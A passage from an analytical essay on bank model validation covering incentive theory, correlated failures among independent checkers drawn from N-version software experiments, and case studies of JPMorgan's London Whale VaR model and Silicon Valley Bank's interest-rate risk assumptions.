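A bank could try to avoid collusion by having one conscientious person both build and criticize the model. *Advocates* (Dewatripont and Tirole, 1999) explains why this can fail even if the person is honest about what they find. In the paper, an organization can move in either of two opposite directions or stay where it is. Evidence may exist on both sides, finding it takes effort, and the organization can base rewards only on its final decision.

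If a single investigator searches both sides and finds strong evidence for each, the findings cancel out and the decision stays where it was, just as it would if the investigator had found nothing. The organization cannot pay for the thorough search without also paying for the idle one, so an investigator who has found evidence on one side has a reason to stop. Using two advocates avoids this problem if each earns a reward when the decision moves in their direction, because each then has a reason to search one side properly. The organization then needs someone to judge between them.

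The result depends on tying rewards to decisions. If a bank could observe and pay for each piece of good analysis, it could reward one person for looking for evidence on both sides. Banks can do this to some extent, since a head of validation can read reports and assess their quality. But *Partisan Advocates* extends the theory to contracts that also reward the information an adviser provides, and still concludes that partisan advisers cost less to hire than impartial ones.

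This supports separation, but for a different reason from the one supervisors usually give. Under the 2011 guidance, a validator was to have no stake in approval, whereas an advocate has a stake in winning the argument against the model. The closest equivalent in a bank is a validator whose reputation depends on finding serious faults. Such a validator will probably search harder than a neutral one, but may also play down evidence in the model's favor. That is acceptable if the developer presents the other side and whoever decides can follow both arguments. The arrangement works badly if the validator's need to find faults delays a good model by six months.

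### Authority without information

Whether reported faults get fixed depends on who controls the decision. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. In their model, a superior who has not studied the options would rather follow an informed subordinate's proposal than choose blindly. The subordinate then has real authority, although the superior keeps the right to overrule.

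A bank's policy might let the head of validation veto any of the 50 models that come up in a year, even though the validation staff can study only 15 of them properly. If the head of validation signs what the developers propose for the other 35, the developers control 70 percent of the decisions despite the veto.

This argument assumes that the superior and the subordinate want roughly similar things, and that choosing blindly is risky enough for the superior to prefer the subordinate's proposal. If a head of validation deeply distrusts the developers, vetoing every unfamiliar model may seem safer. That would protect the bank from bad models, but the bank would also lose many good ones, and the lending business would not tolerate this for long.

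Aghion and Tirole also argue that the more often a superior knows enough to overrule a subordinate, the less reason the subordinate has to investigate, because the work may be wasted. Developers at a bank with very strong validators might therefore test their models less carefully. This gives supervisors a reason to care about developers' own testing, but it doesn't justify weak validation.

The theory leaves the last premise in doubt. When a validator reports a flaw and the developer replies that it is immaterial, a manager who understands neither argument has the formal authority to decide, but other people will in fact settle the question. On this view, validators need both the competence and the influence that supervisors asked for in 2011, because authority is of little use to a validator who cannot win the technical argument.

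### Why separate checkers miss the same faults

The problems discussed so far concern getting people to report or act on what they know. But even an honest and influential validator may miss a fault, and it matters a great deal whether the developer missed it too.

Engineers faced this problem when they began using software to control aircraft and railway signals. One proposal was N-version programming, in which separate teams write several versions of a program from the same specification. The versions run together, and the system uses the majority answer. If their errors are independent, two versions that each fail once in a thousand cases will both fail on the same case only once in a million.

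Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed why this is too optimistic. Their argument carries over to any two people who check the same work. Let x be a type of fault, and let θ(x) be the chance that a checker chosen at random misses it. Two checkers who work separately and never speak to each other both miss a fault of type x with probability

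θ(x) × θ(x) = θ(x)²

For a known type of fault, then, their errors are independent. But the bank does not know in advance which types of fault a model contains, so the figure it needs is the average over all types, weighted by how common each one is. Writing E for that average, the joint miss rate is E[θ²]. The variance of θ, which measures how much difficulty differs between types, is by definition

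Var(θ) = E[θ²] − (E[θ])²

and rearranging gives

E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

The term (E[θ])² is the product of the two checkers' average miss rates. The variance is added to this product. It is never negative, and it is zero only if every type of fault is equally hard to spot.

Suppose two checkers each miss 2 percent of ordinary faults, which make up 90 percent of the total, and half of the subtle ones, which make up the other 10 percent. Each checker then misses 0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 6.8 percent of all faults. If their errors were independent, both would miss 0.068², or 0.46 percent. In fact, both miss 0.9 × 0.02² + 0.1 × 0.5² = 2.5 percent, more than five times as many.

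The reason is that one checker's miss carries information. If the developer has missed a fault, there is a 74 percent chance that it is one of the subtle ones, compared with 10 percent for faults in general. The validator therefore misses 37 percent of the faults that get past the developer, not 6.8 percent. Further checkers help less and less:

| Number of separate checkers | Faults all of them miss, if errors were independent | Faults all of them miss, with the same subtle faults hard for everyone |
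|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.8% | 6.8% |
| 2 | 0.46% | 2.5% |
| 3 | 0.03% | 1.3% |
| 4 | 0.002% | 0.6% |

After the second checker, almost everything left is subtle, so each new one catches only about half of it. A bank that counted developer, validator, internal auditor and outside examiner as four independent barriers would badly underestimate what gets through all of them. (Auditors and examiners do not normally repeat the validation, so the real position is probably worse than the table suggests.)

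Eckhardt and Lee warned that errors are not necessarily independent just because they rarely coincide. The departure from independence depends on how much difficulty varies between inputs, not on its average. In their example, two coins each come up tails with probability 0.4 under one condition and 0.6 under another, and the condition is chosen at random. Each coin gives tails half the time, but both give tails on 26 percent of tosses instead of the 25 percent expected if they were independent. The gap is small because the two conditions are similar. For software, they assumed a much more uneven distribution, in which almost all inputs were easy and a few were hard. Using five versions then reduced the failure rate about a hundredfold, compared with more than a hundred thousandfold if errors were independent. These figures illustrate the size of the effect but do not measure it, because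 Eckhardt and Lee had no data on real programs to estimate the distribution.

How a group combines its members' opinions also matters. Eckhardt and Lee found that if more than half of all programmers would fail on some input, adding versions of the program makes a majority vote less reliable on that input. If each reviewer has a 60 percent chance of missing a flaw, a three-person committee that decides by majority will miss it 65 percent of the time. If a single objection is enough to block the model, the committee will miss the flaw only 22 percent of the time, but it will also block more good models.

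Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, stress that the theory describes an ideal in which two checkers fail independently on any given case. Real checkers who share textbooks, training data or a manager's hints may well not do so. Littlewood et al. also note that probably nobody can estimate θ for a particular kind of case, because that would take many separate attempts at the same task. A bank can use the formula to see that multiplying two miss rates is wrong, but not to calculate the actual chance that both checkers miss an error.

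### Twenty-seven programs and a million tests

Knight and Leveson collected 27 programs written by students to the same specification, nine at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California at Irvine. Each program had to read simulated radar data and decide whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. The researchers told the students not to discuss the project with each other. A program entered the experiment once it had passed 200 test cases. Each program got a different set of cases, so that a common set would not filter out common faults.

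The researchers then ran all 27 programs on a million randomly generated cases and compared their answers with those of another program that had already passed several million tests. Individually, the programs were very good. Six never failed, and 23 were correct on more than 99.9 percent of cases.

Two or more programs failed together on 1,255 cases, and on two of those, eight programs failed at once. Knight and Leveson's test statistic implies that independent errors would have produced about 126 shared failures, roughly a tenth as many. All the common faults they had found in a preliminary analysis involved programs from both universities, so sharing a university did not explain the overlap. One Virginia program failed 323 times, and a particular Irvine program failed on every one of those cases too. If their errors had been independent, the two programs would have been expected to fail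 together about 0.3 times.

The programmers evidently found the same things difficult despite their skill and their distance from one another, and the mistakes they shared were subtle. Four assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles is the same as comparing the angles, which is true in theory but fails in borderline cases when a computer rounds the numbers. Others, when checking whether three points lie on a straight line, forgot one of the two arrangements in which they do. Knight and Leveson did not blame the specification for either mistake. The most experienced real-time programmer in the group, who had worked at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, made several of the same mistakes as other participants.

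Programs also failed on the same inputs because of different mistakes. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990), in *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment*, traced the faults in the 27 programs and found that some inputs were difficult for several parts of the calculation, so programmers could make mistakes in different places and their programs would still fail together. Comparing lists of known faults is therefore not enough for a validator, because a PD model and its benchmark might fail for different reasons on the same group of borrowers, such as people with very short credit histories.

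Supporters of N-version programming, especially Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA and three of his former students, objected to the experiment. They said that the programmers were students working casually, that 200 acceptance cases were too few, and that the task was small, with a six-page specification compared with 64 pages in a later UCLA study. They argued that developers using a rigorous method would have eliminated most of the faults before the programs were accepted.

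Knight and Leveson answered each point in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. Their programs failed on an average of 0.07 percent of cases, a lower rate than in any UCLA experiment with published failure rates. The students had tested the programs themselves, and the 200 cases were only an entry check. The UCLA programmers were students too, and both tasks were small by industrial standards. The critics had counted identical faults but had not tested whether failures coincided more often than chance would predict, so none of their results contradicted the experiment.

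The reply also cited *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*, a NASA study of 20 programs written at four universities. The study used a development method closer to UCLA's and again rejected independence. John Kelly, one of the critics, was one of its authors.

Knight and Leveson have much the stronger case that separately written programs do not make independent errors. Their evidence is overwhelming, another team reached the same result with different programs, and the theory predicts it. Their critics have a better case for doubting that the effect would be as large elsewhere. Knight and Leveson themselves said that their conclusion covered only the problem they had set, and nobody in this dispute had tested professional programmers on a large system. Experiments may be unable to settle the matter for systems that must almost never fail.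 Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no feasible amount of testing could justify assuming independent errors at that level of reliability.

A separate checker catches many errors, though far fewer than it would if its errors were independent of those in the work it checks. The experiment is sometimes wrongly cited as proof that a second version is useless. In their review of the results, Littlewood and colleagues noted that groups of three programs deciding by majority were on average ten times as reliable as single programs, though some groups were worse than some single programs. In another experiment they describe, a second version masked about 70 percent of the failures of the first.

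The question has become practical again for programmers. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) notes that language models have made many versions of a program much cheaper to produce, and that people have started experimenting with them.

### Changing the method, not just the person

If the trouble is that the same things are hard for everyone, a bank should look for a checker who finds different things hard. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended Eckhardt and Lee's theory to teams that must use different methods, such as different programming languages or testing routines. Each method has its own difficulty function, θ_A and θ_B, and the chance that both teams miss the same fault is

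E[θ_A θ_B] = E[θ_A] × E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

The covariance is positive when the same faults are hard for both methods. Unlike the variance in Eckhardt and Lee's formula, it can also be negative, when faults that are hard for one method tend to be easy for the other. The two teams then catch more faults together than they would if their errors were independent.

If the two earlier checkers each still miss 6.8 percent of faults, but the 10 percent that are subtle for one are not subtle for the other, both miss the same fault less often. Their joint miss rate is 0.5 × 0.02, or 1 percent, in each subtle group and 0.02², or 0.04 percent, in the remaining 80 percent of faults. The total is 0.23 percent, half of what independent errors would give and about a tenth of the 2.5 percent for two checkers with the same weakness.

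Littlewood's *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures* reaches a similar result for systems with duplicate components. When the chance of failure varies with operating conditions, two components will fail together more often than independence predicts, but deliberately different designs can in theory make them fail together less often than it predicts. The parallel with lending is fairly close, since two PD models that both rely on recent repayment records will tend to fail in the same recession.

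This suggests that a bank should choose validation work that differs from what the developer did. If the developer fitted a logistic regression to ten years of loans, a validator who does the same will probably struggle with the same borrowers. A validator who reads a sample of loan files, interviews the staff who collect overdue debts, or tests the model on a different lender's data may be worse on average and still catch more of what the developer missed. Suppose this second validator misses 10 percent of faults, whether or not the developer caught them, and the developer misses the usual 6.8 percent. Together they miss 0.68 percent, compared with 2.5 percent for the developer and an equally skilled colleague.

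Negative covariance is possible but not guaranteed. Nobody can tell beforehand that reading loan files will reveal exactly what regression hides, and methods that look different may share a weakness. Littlewood and Miller worked out the best way to divide methods between versions for certain systems in which one working version is enough. For systems that need two out of three versions to agree, they found no simple rule that worked without conditions nobody could verify in practice.

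### What distance costs the checker

Developers know which variables they tried and dropped, which data they distrust, and which results they had to explain away. A validator who sits with them hears about much of this. A validator who works in another building, reports to another manager, and has no friends on the development team has less reason to keep quiet about problems but is also less likely to learn of them.

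Suppose a validator close to the developers finds 80 percent of serious faults but reports only 70 percent of those, so 56 percent reach the bank's managers. Moving the validator away raises the share reported to 95 percent but lowers the share found to 60 percent, so 57 percent reach managers, which is hardly an improvement. If the share found had fallen to 50 percent, the move would have made things worse. Separation helps only if the share reported rises by a larger factor than the share found falls, and that depends on the model. Back-testing a VaR model requires little information from the developers, so distance does almost no harm. But the choice of sample for a PD model can be hard to judge without knowing what the alternatives were.

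Aircraft makers have faced the same choice and reached different decisions. According to Littlewood and colleagues, Boeing rejected separately written software for its 777 because keeping the teams apart would have restricted communication between software and system engineers. Boeing regarded that communication as an important defense against mistakes in the requirements, which separate teams working from the same document would all have copied. Airbus did use different versions of the software on its A320.

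Information from the builder can also pass on the builder's blind spots. In their reply, Knight and Leveson noted that UCLA's 64-page specification told programmers which algorithms and data structures to use, and they quoted the UCLA team's admission that part of it was overspecified and had limited the diversity of the programs. A developer's documentation could affect a validator in the same way. Someone who has just read twenty pages on why a sample is adequate may find it harder to see that it is not. A validator could probably reduce this risk by listing what might be wrong with the model before reading the developer's defense of it, and asking for the data, code and list of rejected alternatives afterwards.

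## Case reports: bank models that validation failed to stop

In January 2012, reviewers at JPMorgan Chase approved a new value-at-risk (VaR) model for a portfolio of credit derivatives. The reported risk fell by half overnight, and the portfolio later lost about $6.2 billion. SR 11-7 had been in force for nine months when the model was approved. The reviewers worked outside the trading office and noticed several of the model's weaknesses before approving it. The bank, a Senate subcommittee and several regulators later investigated, so the review's failures are unusually well documented.

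### A portfolio that outgrew its limit

JPMorgan's Chief Investment Office invested deposits that the bank had not lent out, about $350 billion by 2012. Before the 2008 crisis, the office set up the Synthetic Credit Portfolio to offset the bank's loan losses if many companies defaulted. The portfolio held credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on how likely investors think companies are to default. Some covered a whole index of companies. Others covered a tranche, or slice, of the losses on an index, so one investor pays for the first few defaults and another only if there are many. The price of a tranche depends heavily on whether defaults are likely to come singly or in clusters.

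The Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations found that the portfolio tripled in the first three months of 2012, from $51 billion to $157 billion in net face value (U.S. Senate, *Senate Hearing 113-96, Volume 1*, 2013). JPMorgan's management Task Force, set up to investigate the losses, published its report in January 2013. Most of what is known about the model comes from an appendix to that report.

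The office's old VaR model captured the risk of a general rise in the cost of insuring against default, but it treated clustering crudely. The Task Force accepted that this mattered more as the office bought more tranches. This was a sound technical reason to build a new model, and new capital rules were another. A less respectable motive was that one of the London traders thought the old model's VaR was too high. He told a quantitative analyst who reported to him to build a replacement. The office considered borrowing a model from JPMorgan's investment bank, which traded similar products, but decided against it.

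The analyst had never built a VaR model before. According to the Task Force, he asked for more support and did not get it.

### Two months of review

In late November 2011, the analyst submitted his model to the Model Review Group, a separate unit whose approval it needed. JPMorgan's *CIO Task Force Update* (2012), a presentation to investors, described the group as independent. It was independent in the supervisors' sense, because its members had not built the model and would not trade on it.

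The reviewers concentrated on the theory, and they were probably right that the new method handled clustering better than the old one. Their back-test compared the model's figures with actual profit and loss on only some of the trading days in a two-month period. The analyst told them that the office lacked the data for a longer test, and the Task Force found that neither the reviewers nor the office's own risk managers objected.

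The reviewers also did not compare the new model's results with the old model's. They reasoned that a comparison was unnecessary because the new model was more sophisticated and would therefore be more accurate. This was a serious mistake, because a VaR that halves while the positions stay the same needs an explanation. The reviewers could have asked the analyst to show how much of the fall came from the better treatment of clustering and how much from anything else.

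They did notice how the office ran the model. Business Insider's *How The London Whale Debacle Is Partly The Result Of An Error* quotes the Task Force's description of a chain of Excel spreadsheets that someone had to complete by hand, copying data from one to the next. Some tranches also traded so rarely that the office entered the same price for several days in a row. The model treated an unchanged price as a sign of low volatility, when often it meant only that nobody had traded.

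The portfolio grew while the reviewers worked, and in mid-January it pushed the whole bank over its VaR limit for four days running. Senior managers, including the chief executive, Jamie Dimon, temporarily raised the limit from $125 million to $140 million. JPMorgan later told investors that they did so because they expected the new model to produce a lower VaR. On 23 January, the trader told the analyst by email to "keep the pressure on our friends in Model Validation". The Task Force found some evidence that the reviewers sped up as a result and may have been more willing to overlook the operating problems.

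The reviewers approved the model at the end of January. They described the manual process as error-prone and attached an action plan under which the office would automate it at about the time of the approval. The Task Force concluded that the reviewers had no basis for thinking the office could do this so quickly. The office never automated the process, and nobody checked afterwards whether it had.

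According to the Senate investigators, the office's VaR fell from $132 million to $66 million when it switched models. The bank was back within its limit, although the traders had not reduced the portfolio.

### Dividing by a sum instead of an average

The model needed to know how much certain quantities moved from day to day. One of them was the hazard rate, which is the chance that a company defaults in the next short period, given that it has survived so far. The analyst intended to measure each move as a proportion of the average of the old and new rates:

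relative change = (new − old) / [(new + old) / 2]

The spreadsheet instead contained

relative change = (new − old) / (new + old)

Suppose a hazard rate rises from 2.0 to 2.2 percent. The average is 2.1, so the intended formula gives 0.2 / 2.1, or 9.5 percent. The sum is 4.2, so the spreadsheet gives 0.2 / 4.2, or 4.8 percent. The spreadsheet's result is always half the correct figure, because the sum of two numbers is twice their average. Halving every daily move also halves the calculated volatility, and therefore the VaR of a simple portfolio, which is proportional to volatility.

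The Task Force thought the formula error had probably halved the volatility of the inputs it affected and lowered VaR, but could not tell by how much. The error may not have affected every instrument, and the same mistake in the correlation estimates would have offset some of the effect. Some of the fall in VaR from $132 million to $66 million presumably came from the better theory, and some from the stale prices. Treasury & Risk's *Spreadsheet Snags* (2013) described the error as a very common kind of problem and, on its effect, reported only that it lowered VaR.

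A reviewer who recalculated one cell with a calculator would have seen this error. If it did halve VaR, a short back-test would probably have exposed it too. JPMorgan's reported VaR was supposed to cover 95 percent of days, so losses should exceed it on one day in 20. If daily results follow a normal distribution, losses exceed half the correct VaR on about one day in five. Over 20 trading days, a validator would then expect about four exceptions instead of one. If the days are independent, a validator who questions any model with three or more exceptions would catch the halved VaR about 81 percent of the time and wrongly question an accurate one about 8 percent of the time.

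It isn't clear why the reviewers' own back-test did not reveal a problem, but the error may have been introduced later. The Task Force found that the office changed its formulas and code frequently, with too few controls, so the spreadsheet that calculated VaR in March may have differed from the one the reviewers tested in December. If so, ongoing monitoring failed as much as the first validation did.

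In early April, journalists reported on the London trader's enormous positions. On 10 April, the portfolio lost about $400 million, six times the VaR that the new model gave when the office adopted it. In early May, the bank replaced the new model with the old one, and it found the division error only after that. The bank had told investors in April that the office's average VaR for the first quarter was $67 million. On 10 May, it announced that the figure had been $129 million.

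JPMorgan also replaced the old model. *JPMorgan Switches Risk Model Again After Whale Loss*, a Bloomberg story on the Better Markets site, reported in 2013 that the bank had moved to at least its fourth VaR model for these positions since January 2012.

### Incentives, competence and influence

The 2011 guidance made effective challenge depend on incentives, competence and influence, and JPMorgan had trouble with all of them.

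The clearest incentive problem was that the analyst who built the model reported to a trader who wanted a lower number and was over his limit during the review. The Model Review Group existed to correct for this conflict. Its members had no stake in the portfolio, but they acquired a stake in approving the model, because the emails and the breached limit meant that delay would bring them trouble and approval, in the short run, would not.

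The reviewers understood credit derivatives well enough to judge the theory, and they recognized that the spreadsheets were risky. But they do not seem to have thought it their job to check whether the spreadsheets calculated what the theory required, even though the 2011 guidance warned of errors at any point from design to implementation. Banks that hire mathematicians to validate models may often neglect spreadsheet checks, because reviewing a derivation is more interesting than checking cells.

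The group's influence is harder to assess. The reviewers had the formal power to refuse approval, but senior managers were counting on them to grant it. The bank had already raised its limit temporarily on the assumption that a lower VaR was coming. A refusal would have left managers with a portfolio that broke the permanent limit and a temporary limit that was about to expire.

The reviewers found and documented the manual process but let the office use the model before it was automated, although the 2011 guidance called for at least tight constraints until the developer fixed the problem. Nobody was responsible for making sure the fix happened, and the office already had the approval it wanted. If the approval had expired automatically after 30 days without automation, the traders themselves would have pressed for the fix.

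The group missed the division error, if it was there to find, and more skill or time might have helped. It did find the spreadsheet problem, but its finding changed nothing. Making the reviewers even more separate from the traders would probably have done little about either failure.

A correct VaR might not have prevented the bank's losses. The Senate investigators counted more than 330 breaches of the office's risk limits and advisory thresholds in the first four months of 2012, across several measures, and managers mostly responded by raising the limits or questioning the measures. They might have done the same if they had seen a VaR of $129 million instead of $67 million. But a continuing breach of the bank-wide limit would have kept the attention of people outside the office on the portfolio. The new model ended that breach in the same quarter that the portfolio tripled.

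The OCC, an outside supervisor, also missed a chance to intervene. According to the Senate investigators, the bank told the OCC in January that a new model would cut the office's VaR by 44 percent, and the OCC did not question it. The OCC's later enforcement order cited the bank's inadequate development and implementation of models. JPMorgan settled with the OCC and the Federal Reserve on 14 January 2013 and told its shareholders that its own Task Force had recommended many of the steps the regulators required.

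### The price-checkers in the same office

The Chief Investment Office had another separate control, a valuation control group that tested the traders' prices against outside ones at the end of each month. It failed in the same quarter. The tests were needed because credit derivatives of this kind have no single official price. Dealers quote a lower price at which they will buy and a higher one at which they will sell, and the bank's traders chose a value within that range at the end of each day. A trader can hide some of a loss by always choosing the favorable end.

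The SEC, the US securities regulator, brought a case against the bank over this in September 2013. It found that the group was understaffed, badly supervised and unequipped for a portfolio this large and complex. The group did not adequately document how it tested prices, and much of the testing was subjective. In its announcement, the SEC called the group "woefully ineffective and insufficiently independent from the traders it was supposed to police". JPMorgan admitted the facts in the order and paid the SEC $200 million. The bank had already restated its results for the first quarter of 2012, reducing its net income by $459 million. US prosecutors charged two of the traders with hiding losses but dropped the charges in 2017.

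The usual argument for independence fits the price-checkers better than the model reviewers, who already worked in a separate office. The price-checkers belonged to the office whose prices they tested, and they gave too much weight to the traders' judgment. Moving them out of that office and hiring more of them would have been an obvious improvement.

The two controls also depended on each other. The VaR back-test for these positions used profits and losses based on prices the traders had chosen. If traders shade their prices to hide losses, fewer days will show a loss larger than VaR, and an overly optimistic model will look better than it is. The model also estimated volatility from past prices. A validator who assumed that somebody else had checked the prices would have been relying on a group that was barely functioning. No investigator seems to have measured how much this contributed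 to the VaR problem, but it does show that two controls that depend on each other can provide less protection than two independent ones.

According to the SEC, senior managers learned about the valuation group's weaknesses from internal reviews that they commissioned in late April 2012, after the portfolio had begun to lose value badly. The group was understaffed in April and very likely had been in December, but nobody looked into it while the portfolio was doing well.

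### Silicon Valley Bank's deposit assumption

The failure of Silicon Valley Bank, a California lender to technology companies, did not require a mistake in a formula. The bank tripled in size between 2019 and 2021 as its customers deposited the money they raised from investors. It put much of this money into long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose in 2022. On 8 March 2023, the bank announced that it had sold $21 billion of securities at a loss of $1.8 billion. Customers withdrew more than $40 billion the next day, and the bank closed on 10 March. According to beSpacific's summary of a later report, the Federal Reserve's Inspector General estimated the cost to the deposit insurance fund at $16.1 billion.

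Banks use models to estimate this kind of risk. A common measure is the economic value of equity, the present value of what the bank owns minus the present value of what it owes. The bank simulates a rise in interest rates and calculates how much this value falls. The calculation is easy for bonds. If a bond portfolio has a duration of five years, a rise of one percentage point in rates lowers its value by about 5 percent.

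Deposits are much harder to value, because customers can withdraw them at any time but usually don't. A deposit that stays for four years at a low rate is cheap long-term borrowing for the bank, and it becomes more valuable when market rates rise. In the model, this gain offsets part of the loss on the bonds. The size of the offset depends on how long the bank assumes the deposits will stay.

The table shows how a rise of one percentage point in interest rates would affect an invented bank with $100 million of bonds, $90 million of deposits and $10 million of equity.

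| Assumed duration of deposits | Loss on bonds | Offsetting gain on deposits | Fall in equity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | $5.0 million | $0.9 million | $4.1 million (41%) |
| 2 years | $5.0 million | $1.8 million | $3.2 million (32%) |
| 4 years | $5.0 million | $3.6 million | $1.4 million (14%) |

If the bank's limit is a fall of 20 percent, it breaches the limit when it assumes two years and complies when it assumes four. It can therefore get back within the limit either by selling bonds or by changing that assumption.

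The Federal Reserve's (2023) review of Silicon Valley Bank's failure found that the bank had exceeded its long-term limits on interest-rate risk on and off since 2017. In April 2022, the bank lengthened the assumed duration of its deposits, citing a consultant's study and its own analysis. This lowered the measured risk without reducing the actual risk. The reviewers found the change poorly supported. Deposits had grown so fast that the bank had little history on which to base the assumption, its customers were unlike other banks' customers, and rising rates tend to make people move their money sooner, which argues for a shorter duration. During the same period, the bank removed hedges that would have protected it against higher rates.

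The bank did something similar with its liquidity tests, which simulate a sudden outflow of deposits. It failed them in 2022 and then switched to less conservative assumptions. One such change might be an honest difference of opinion about a difficult estimate, but that is hard to believe of two in the same year, both made after the bank failed its own tests and both making the tests easier to pass.

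The April change was a material change to a model, so SR 11-7 called for validation. A competent validator could have raised each of the reviewers' objections at the time, since none of them depended on knowing what happened in 2023. Someone inside the bank would still have had to evaluate any consultant's study supporting the change, and with more care than usual if its findings happened to solve the bank's problem.

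Executives' pay at the bank depended on short-term earnings and return on equity, with no measure of risk, according to the Federal Reserve's review. The bank also had no chief risk officer for most of 2022. A validator who challenged the new assumption would have been telling managers to give up income, without a senior officer whose job was to support the validator.

The Federal Reserve's examiners noted weaknesses in the bank's management of interest-rate risk in their 2020, 2021 and 2022 examinations, but they did not issue a formal finding until November 2022. That finding concerned the bank's interest-rate simulations. The bank's managers had expected higher rates to increase its income, but by then higher rates were reducing it. The examiners also planned to lower the bank's rating for interest-rate risk, but the bank failed before they finished.

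Michael Barr, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, wrote in the letter introducing the review that supervisors "failed to take forceful enough action". The bank had 31 open supervisory findings when it failed, about three times the average for similar banks. One of the Federal Reserve's four main conclusions was that supervisors who identified vulnerabilities did not do enough to make the bank fix them quickly. JPMorgan's action plan had the same weakness, but here the problems went unfixed even though the government examiners had legal powers that no internal validator has.

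People outside JPMorgan's trading office believed a wrong VaR because the model had been approved. But at Silicon Valley Bank, the managers who relied on the new figure were close to the people who had changed the assumption, and they knew that the old assumption had put the bank over its limit. A validation report might have embarrassed them, but they could have learned little from it about the direction of the risk.

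### Who wrote the reports

Each of these accounts comes from an organization with something at stake. Michael Cavanagh, who led JPMorgan's Task Force, worked for Jamie Dimon, and the U.S. Senate's witness list shows that he was also co-chief executive of the company's corporate and investment bank. Gandel (2013), in *JPMorgan’s London Whale review*, pointed out that the Task Force described its views of Dimon as consistent with Dimon's own conclusions about himself. Wall Street on Parade's *JPMorgan Puts Jamie Dimon Underlings In Charge of Investigating Dimon’s Failures* made the same complaint more bluntly and quoted the Task Force's warning that regulators and others might see the facts differently.

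A bank in this position has reason to emphasize the spreadsheet error, because an analyst's mistake in a formula is easy to understand and fix, and it draws attention away from the managers who raised the limits. The Task Force did not claim that the error caused the losses, and press accounts have sometimes given it more weight than the Task Force did. But the most damaging details about the Model Review Group, including the skipped comparison and the automation that never happened, are fairly credible because they are admissions against the bank's interest.

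The Senate subcommittee, which could demand documents and had no reason to protect the bank, read the events more harshly, as an attempt to hide risk. Its chairman, Carl Levin, had helped write the Volcker Rule, which restricts banks from trading on their own account, and regulators were still drafting the detailed rules when he held his hearing. A scandal about a bank gambling with deposits strengthened the case for strict rules. His Republican colleague John McCain joined the investigation, which makes simple partisanship unlikely. Several former members of the London staff declined to be interviewed, including the trader who wrote about keeping up the pressure. The two investigations agree on the main facts about the model, but they drew on many of the same emails, so any gap in those emails would affect both.

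The SEC's order was a settlement, so the two sides presumably negotiated its wording. It still carries more weight than most settlements because the bank admitted the facts, whereas companies usually neither admit nor deny them.

The Federal Reserve reviewed its own work in the Silicon Valley Bank case. It criticized its supervisors severely, but it chose which causes to emphasize. American Action Forum's *A Mea Culpa from the Fed* objected that the Federal Reserve blamed the loosening of rules for mid-sized banks after 2018 instead of inflation and its own interest-rate increases. Barr, who led the review, wanted stricter rules, and he had taken office in July 2022, so most of the decisions he criticized were his predecessors'. These points cast little doubt on the finding about deposit assumptions, which doesn't depend on who was to blame for the rise in rates. The Inspector General separately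 reached similar conclusions about supervision, as the Federal Reserve emphasized, but the Inspector General is part of the Federal Reserve.

### The cases nobody writes up

Case reports are good evidence of how a control can fail. JPMorgan's experience in 2012 is enough to show that validation can fail even when the reviewers are outside the trading office and have the right to refuse approval. It also shows how the failure happened step by step, which a statistic on VaR exceptions could not do.

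These reports cannot show how often validation works. If a bank drops a model because a validator rejected it, the model causes no loss, so there is no hearing or published report. Suppose that one in five seriously flawed models in use eventually causes a loss large enough for a public inquiry. In one banking system, developers build 100 seriously flawed models and validators stop 90, so ten go into use and two lead to inquiries. In another, developers build only ten and validators stop none, so again ten go into use and two lead to inquiries. The inquiry reports would describe two failed validations in either system, though validators stop 90% of the flawed models in the first and none in the second.

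The same difficulty affects the explanations. Investigators at JPMorgan found an email pressing for approval, a manual process and an unfinished action plan, but these may not have caused the failure. Managers press for approval all the time, and many banks approve models with repairs outstanding. To tell whether an open action item is a warning sign, investigators would need to know how many models with open items did no harm, and inquiries into a single disaster don't collect that information. Investigators also know the outcome, which makes the warnings look clearer than they were in January 2012.

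Models that overstate risk leave hardly any trace. If a VaR model gives twice the correct figure, the bank takes less risk than it could and earns less, but this doesn't lead to a Senate investigation. Case reports therefore give the impression that models nearly always understate risk. The incentives at both banks suggest that understatement is the more common error, but these cases can't establish that, because a model that overstated risk would never have been among them. Settling the question requires results from many banks, collected regardless of whether anything went wrong.

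## Statistical studies: whether validated bank models report risk accurately

To measure how often validated models are wrong, and in which direction, researchers need forecasts and outcomes from many banks, not just those investigated after a loss. The best data come from the models that determine how much capital a bank must hold. Studies have found that these models often understated risk, especially at banks short of capital, although value-at-risk (VaR) figures overstated it in calm years. Most of these studies compare banks or examine the effect of their incentives, so they provide much less evidence of what validation contributed.

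### Why capital models are a good test

Capital is the shareholders' money that absorbs a bank's losses. Under the Basel II rules, which Germany introduced in 2007, a bank with its supervisor's permission can use its own estimates of the probability of default (PD) to work out how much capital it needs for each loan:

required capital = 8% × risk weight × size of loan

The risk weight rises with the PD. For a typical unsecured company loan with a PD of 0.38 percent, it is about 65 percent, so a €100 loan requires about €5.20 of capital. A bank that reports a lower PD can lend more, or pay larger dividends, with the same capital.

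The saving can be large for trading risk too. Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng calculated in *The Strategic Under-Reporting of Bank Risk* (2017) that their sample banks' VaR-based capital requirements averaged $1.67 billion in 2008, about 4 percent of the banks' core capital and half of what they paid in dividends.

German supervisors examined each PD model before approving it, and the bank had to show that it had used the model internally for at least three years. After approval, the bank had to validate the model every year by comparing its estimates with the defaults that followed, and adjust it if they did not fit. Researchers can make the same comparison, because a borrower either defaults within the year or does not.

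A validator with no stake in a model still works for a bank that saves money when the model's risk estimates are low. Separate reporting lines can shield the validator from the developer's motives, but not from the bank's interest in low estimates, which the chief executive shares.

### German banks' estimates for the same borrowers

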